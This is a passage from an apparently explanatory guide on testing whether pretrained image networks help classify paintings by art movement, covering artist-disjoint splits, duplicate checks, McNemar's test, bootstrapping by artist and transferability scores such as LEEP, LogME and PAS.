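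A small part of the drop may occur because holding out an artist removes nine possible neighbours from the correct movement and none from the other three. This makes a wrong answer slightly more likely even if the features carry no information about the artist. Removing nine works by other painters of the same movement instead would help control for this. The imbalance probably doesn't explain the result for Surrealism, because it also applies to Impressionism, which lost less than four points.

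Ashton also used the nearest neighbours to predict the artist, and 46.6% of the predictions were correct, compared with 3.1% by chance. Gorky was correctly identified for 90% of his paintings, but only 20% of them were classified as Abstract Expressionism when his other paintings were excluded. Pollock, Rothko and Newman were just as recognisable, yet they scored 100% on style when held out. Across all 32 artists, the correlation between being recognisable and being classified correctly by style was only 0.06, so artist recognition alone does not predict which painters will be misclassified by style.

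Ashton repeated the artist-disjoint test with three other encoders, including a ResNet-50 with supervised ImageNet weights.

| Movement | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | ResNet-50 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract Expressionism | 0.850 | 0.950 | 0.913 | 0.538 |
| Cubism | 0.800 | 0.838 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| Impressionism | 0.900 | 0.925 | 0.875 | 0.813 |
| Surrealism | 0.513 | 0.638 | 0.375 | 0.500 |

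Ashton relies only on the order of the movements within each column and warns against comparing accuracies between encoders, which differ in training data, objective and architecture. Surrealism comes last in every column, but for the ImageNet ResNet-50 it trails Abstract Expressionism by only three paintings out of 80. Ashton suggests that a network trained to recognise objects by their texture may struggle with gestural abstraction, which has texture but no objects.

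The movements also differ in what they depict. Impressionist landscapes and Cubist still lifes would be fairly easy to separate by subject, so even the artist-disjoint scores do not measure style alone. Ashton also trained no network from scratch, so the experiment does not measure how much pretraining helps.

For a museum's own test, the artists in the validation set also need to differ from those in the training set. Otherwise, tuning will favour settings that help a network recognise painters. This split is impossible when the task is to name the artist, because every artist has to appear in training. It then helps to keep each series of closely related works, such as Monet's haystacks, on one side of the split.

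### Duplicates and overlap with the pretraining data

A photograph of a painting and a detail cropped from it can end up on opposite sides of a split. To find such pairs, Ashton computed the cosine similarity between the CLIP features of every two paintings, with 0.95 as the threshold for flagging a pair. No pair reached it, and the closest two, at 0.949, were different works by Miró. A fixed threshold therefore can't reliably separate duplicates from similar works, and someone has to look at the closest pairs. A small detail of a large canvas could also score well below 0.95.

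Splitting by artist keeps most duplicates together, but not those listed under different names, such as a workshop copy or a painting with a disputed attribution. Recording a checksum for every image file is also worthwhile. Ashton tried to collect the same 320 works again from the live WikiArt site by matching titles and retrieved only 235.

Overlap with the pretraining data is harder to rule out. ImageNet's images are available to search, but OpenAI has not released the images it used to train the original CLIP, so outsiders cannot check them directly. OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M are easier to check. The cleanest test set for any web-trained backbone is works the museum has never published online. If the backbone's lead is much smaller on those works than on famous ones of similar difficulty, the famous ones may have been in its pretraining data.

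When the labels name objects, their overlap with ImageNet's categories matters. Kim and colleagues note that Office-Home and DomainNet share many categories with ImageNet, such as chair, clock and table. A museum can report the gain from pretraining separately for labels that ImageNet has and labels that it lacks, because an overall average could hide that pretraining helps with chairs but not with angels.

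### Testing whether the difference is due to chance

Suppose a fine-tuned network and a scratch network both classify the same 1,000 test paintings, with these results:

| | Scratch right | Scratch wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained right | 600 | 90 |
| Pretrained wrong | 60 | 250 |

The pretrained network is right on 690 paintings and the scratch network on 660, so the gain is 3 points. The 850 paintings on which both are right or both are wrong do not favour either network. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 150. If the networks were equally accurate, about half of these should favour each. With *b* paintings right only with pretraining and *c* right only from scratch, the statistic is

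χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (90 − 60)² / (90 + 60) = 900 / 150 = 6.0

Stata's *Approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using H2OML* (2025) explains that, for large samples, one can compare this statistic with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Two equally accurate networks would give a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and 6.0 or more about 1.4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is roughly 0.6 to 5.4 points.

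The 69% and 66% come from the same paintings, so they shouldn't be treated as results from two separate sets. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, found that the usual test for a difference between two proportions gives too many false positives in some situations, and advised against ever using it. In this example, the test could instead miss a real difference, because it ignores how often the two networks agree. It would give a p-value of about 0.15.

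Of the five tests Dietterich compared, only McNemar's had an acceptable rate of false positives when researchers can train each method just once. But it compares two particular trained networks, and another seed or training set might reverse the result. If each method can be trained ten times, Dietterich recommends a test that involves splitting the data in half five times, each time training on each half and testing on the other. For paintings, each artist's work should also stay within one half of each split. However, training on half the paintings will often make pretraining look more useful than it is with the full collection.

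### Resampling by artist

McNemar's test assumes that the paintings are independent, but works by the same artist are not. If pretraining helps a network recognise one late Turner as Romantic, it will probably help with others too, so twenty Turners provide less evidence than twenty paintings by twenty artists.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Give each painting a score of 1 if only the pretrained network is right, −1 if only the scratch network is right, and 0 otherwise. If every artist has *m* test paintings, and the scores of two works by the same artist have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of

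1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 50 artists, 20 works each and a correlation of just 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The statistic falls from 6.0 to about 2.1, and the p-value rises to about 0.15. The confidence interval for the 3-point gain widens to between −1.1 and 7.1 points, so it now includes zero.

In practice nobody knows ρ, and artists have different numbers of works. Resampling whole artists, a form of the bootstrap, avoids both problems:

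1. For each test artist, record the number of paintings and the sum of their scores.
2. Draw artists at random with replacement until there are as many as in the real test set. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Add up the scores of the drawn artists and divide by their total number of paintings. This gives one possible value of the gain.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

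If the range includes zero, the measured gain may be due to chance. Adding artists is usually the best fix, since more works by the same artists will help little. With only eight artists in a movement, as in Ashton's dataset, even this range will be unreliable.

The range reflects the choice of test artists but not random differences between training runs. To account for those differences, one can average each painting's score over several pairs of seeds before resampling, and report the spread between seeds alongside the range.

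### Scores that predict transfer: LEEP

Fine-tuning every available backbone takes a lot of computing time. Transferability scores are meant to predict which pretrained model will do best after fine-tuning, without fine-tuning any of them.

LEEP, which Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, introduced, needs only one pass of the labelled images through the original ImageNet classifier. The classifier gives each painting *i* a probability *p*ᵢ(*z*) for every ImageNet label *z*, even though none of the labels may fit. LEEP then measures how well those probabilities predict the new labels *y*:

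1. Average the probabilities to find how often each ImageNet label occurs together with each new label. If *n* is the number of paintings, *P*(*y*, *z*) is the sum of *p*ᵢ(*z*) over the paintings with label *y*, divided by *n*.
2. Divide by the overall frequency of *z* to get *P*(*y* | *z*), the probability of each new label given an ImageNet label.
3. Calculate the probability this gives to each painting's correct label, and average the logarithms:

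LEEP = (1/*n*) Σᵢ log Σ_z *P*(*y*ᵢ | *z*) *p*ᵢ(*z*)

Take four paintings and, for simplicity, a classifier with only two labels, "lakeside" and "guitar".

| Painting | Lakeside | Guitar | Probability of the correct style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressionist 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Impressionist 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Cubist 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Cubist 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

The "lakeside" probabilities add up to 1.6 for the Impressionist paintings and 0.4 for the Cubist ones, so *P*(Impressionist | lakeside) is 1.6/2.0 = 0.8. Similarly, *P*(Impressionist | guitar) is 0.4/2.0 = 0.2. The first painting's probability of being Impressionist is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The average natural logarithm of the last column is about −0.39. A classifier that gave both labels a probability of 0.5 for every painting would score log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so this classifier contains some useful information.

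LEEP can be misleading for paintings. In the example, the score is high because the Impressionists painted lakes and the Cubists painted guitars, which has little to do with brushwork. LEEP could also miss excellent style features that a network's ImageNet labels do not reflect. The score also falls as the number of classes rises. With 27 equally common styles, an uninformative classifier would score −log 27 ≈ −3.3. LEEP scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same images and labels.

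### LogME

LogME ignores the ImageNet labels and uses the frozen features instead, so it also works with self-supervised models. You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, start from a problem with linear probes. A backbone may produce 2,000 features per image, and with few images some final layer will fit the labels well by luck. They therefore average over all possible final layers:

*p*(*y* | *F*) = ∫ *p*(*v*) *p*(*y* | *F*, *v*) d*v*

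*F* holds the features of all the images, *y* their labels and *v* the final layer's weights. The prior *p*(*v*) gives very large weights a low probability. The average is high only if many plausible final layers fit the labels fairly well, which seldom happens by chance. Two other numbers set the expected size of the weights and the noise in the labels, and the method chooses the values that maximize the average. LogME is the logarithm of this maximum, divided by the number of images. For classification, You and colleagues treat each class as a separate yes-or-no quantity and average the scores over the classes.

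Calculating LogME for a ResNet-50 on the aircraft photographs took 50 seconds, including 37 to extract the features, while fine-tuning with a full search for settings took about 45 hours. On a dataset of textures, whose classes have little in common with ImageNet's, LEEP ranked ten ImageNet models in roughly the wrong order, while LogME still did reasonably well. Style labels also have little in common with ImageNet's classes, which is a reason to prefer LogME for them.

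### PAS, for unlabelled paintings

LEEP and LogME both need labelled target images. PAS is for domain adaptation, where only the photographs have labels. Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, calculate the average direction of the features for each class of photograph and then measure each painting's distance from every class. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. If *d*₁ is the distance to the nearest class and *d*₂ the distance to the next nearest,

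PAS = average of (*d*₂ − *d*₁) / *d*₂ over all the paintings

A painting at a distance of 0.30 from "horse" and 0.50 from "cow" contributes 0.20/0.50 = 0.40. A painting with distances of 0.48 and 0.50 contributes only 0.04, because the features barely separate the two classes. However, PAS treats the nearest class as correct, so a painted horse at 0.30 from "cow" and 0.50 from "horse" also contributes 0.40.

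This assumption caused problems on a benchmark of images that contain several objects. An image could be very close to the class of one object but be labeled as another. The same could happen with crowded paintings.

On DomainNet's paintings, PAS worked well for choosing labelled source images. For all four backbones that Diniz and colleagues compared, it ranked photographs, clip art and sketches in the same order as the average accuracy of published adaptation methods. It was much less useful for choosing a backbone. With photographs as the source, PAS was similar for ResNet-101 (0.159) and the transformer DeiT-Base (0.165), but their average accuracies on paintings were 52.2% and 72.9%. The two averages come from different sets of adaptation methods, which may explain part of that gap.

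The rank correlation between PAS and accuracy was 0.88 across four benchmarks but 0.56 within DomainNet. A version of the score that used the true labels should have done better, yet its correlation within DomainNet was only 0.21, so some of PAS's success on DomainNet may be due to chance.

### How reliable the scores are

Which score works best depends on the images and the purpose. *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues, 2022) compared five scores in 715,000 experimental set-ups. For choosing between ImageNet architectures for classification, NLEEP was best in 73% of set-ups, LogME in 17% and LEEP in 1%. NLEEP is a variant of LEEP that replaces the ImageNet labels with clusters it finds in the features. For choosing pretraining data for labelling every pixel in an image, LogME was best in 56% of set-ups and NLEEP in 4%.

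Changing the target dataset altered the ranking of the scores more than changing the candidate models or the measure of success. The 418,000 classification set-ups are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they reuse 19 architectures on nine datasets, none of them a collection of art. When success was judged only by whether the top-ranked model came close to the best accuracy, LogME won more often than NLEEP (53% against 30%).

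Later checks were less favorable to these scores. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, examined a standard benchmark of 11 ImageNet models and found that one fixed ranking, which ignored the target images, beat every score they tested. They measured agreement with the fine-tuned results on a scale from −1 to 1 that gives extra weight to the best models. The fixed ranking averaged 0.91, and LogME, the best of the scores, averaged 0.57.

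The fixed ranking mostly puts larger networks first, but it places GoogLeNet above the larger Inception-v3, so known results may have partly guided Singh and colleagues. Their other test does not have this problem. When they removed the larger versions of the same architectures, agreement fell below 0.6 for every score on most datasets. The scores had mainly distinguished large networks from small ones, which anyone can do by looking up their size.

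Scores for ranking pretrained models are even less reliable on small collections. Claßen and colleagues drew five random subsets of about 27 breast scans and used LogME to rank 12 pretrained models on each. A model pretrained on blood cells came first on four subsets and last on the other. Even with all the training images, the seven scores they tested agreed poorly with the fine-tuned results on every medical dataset. No score can reliably rank models that are nearly tied, and the fine-tuned results also varied. The blood cell model came third, sixth or tenth depending on the images used for fine-tuning.

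As Claßen and colleagues point out, none of these scores can be used to detect negative transfer, because they only rank pretrained models against one another. A museum could use LogME to reduce twenty backbones to three or four, but it would still need to compare those with a model trained from scratch to find out whether any of them helps. With only a few candidates, a linear probe tested on held-out artists takes little more computation than LogME and measures accuracy directly.

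### From results to the next experiment

The same result can have several causes, so the next step is often a run that would separate them.

| Result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen features lose to scratch, fine-tuned weights win | The upper layers suit photographs of objects, but the lower layers help, as on RASTA | Fine-tune the whole network, and try freezing only the lowest layers |
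| Frozen features match or beat fine-tuning | The collection is small, or the fine-tuning steps are too large | Try smaller steps, or train a probe first and then fine-tune |
| Scratch network scores badly even on its training paintings | It has not finished learning | Double the training time and try larger steps |
| Scratch network does well on its training paintings but badly on validation | Overfitting | Add augmentation or try a smaller architecture before reporting a gain |
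| Fine-tuned and scratch networks end up equal | There are enough labelled paintings, and pretraining mainly saves time | Compare them on artists new to both, where a gain may remain |
| Fine-tuned network loses to scratch with every seed | Unsuitable settings, a very small network, or real negative transfer | Widen the search and try a larger network; if the loss remains, use the scratch network or other weights |
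| Web-trained backbone wins by a wide margin | Its features suit art better, or it has seen the test paintings | Repeat the test on works never published online |
| Accuracy drops sharply when artists are held out | The network recognises painters | Add more artists, and report the artist-disjoint score |
| McNemar's test finds a gain, but the range from resampling artists includes zero | A few artists supply most of the gain | List the gain for each artist and add new artists to the test set |
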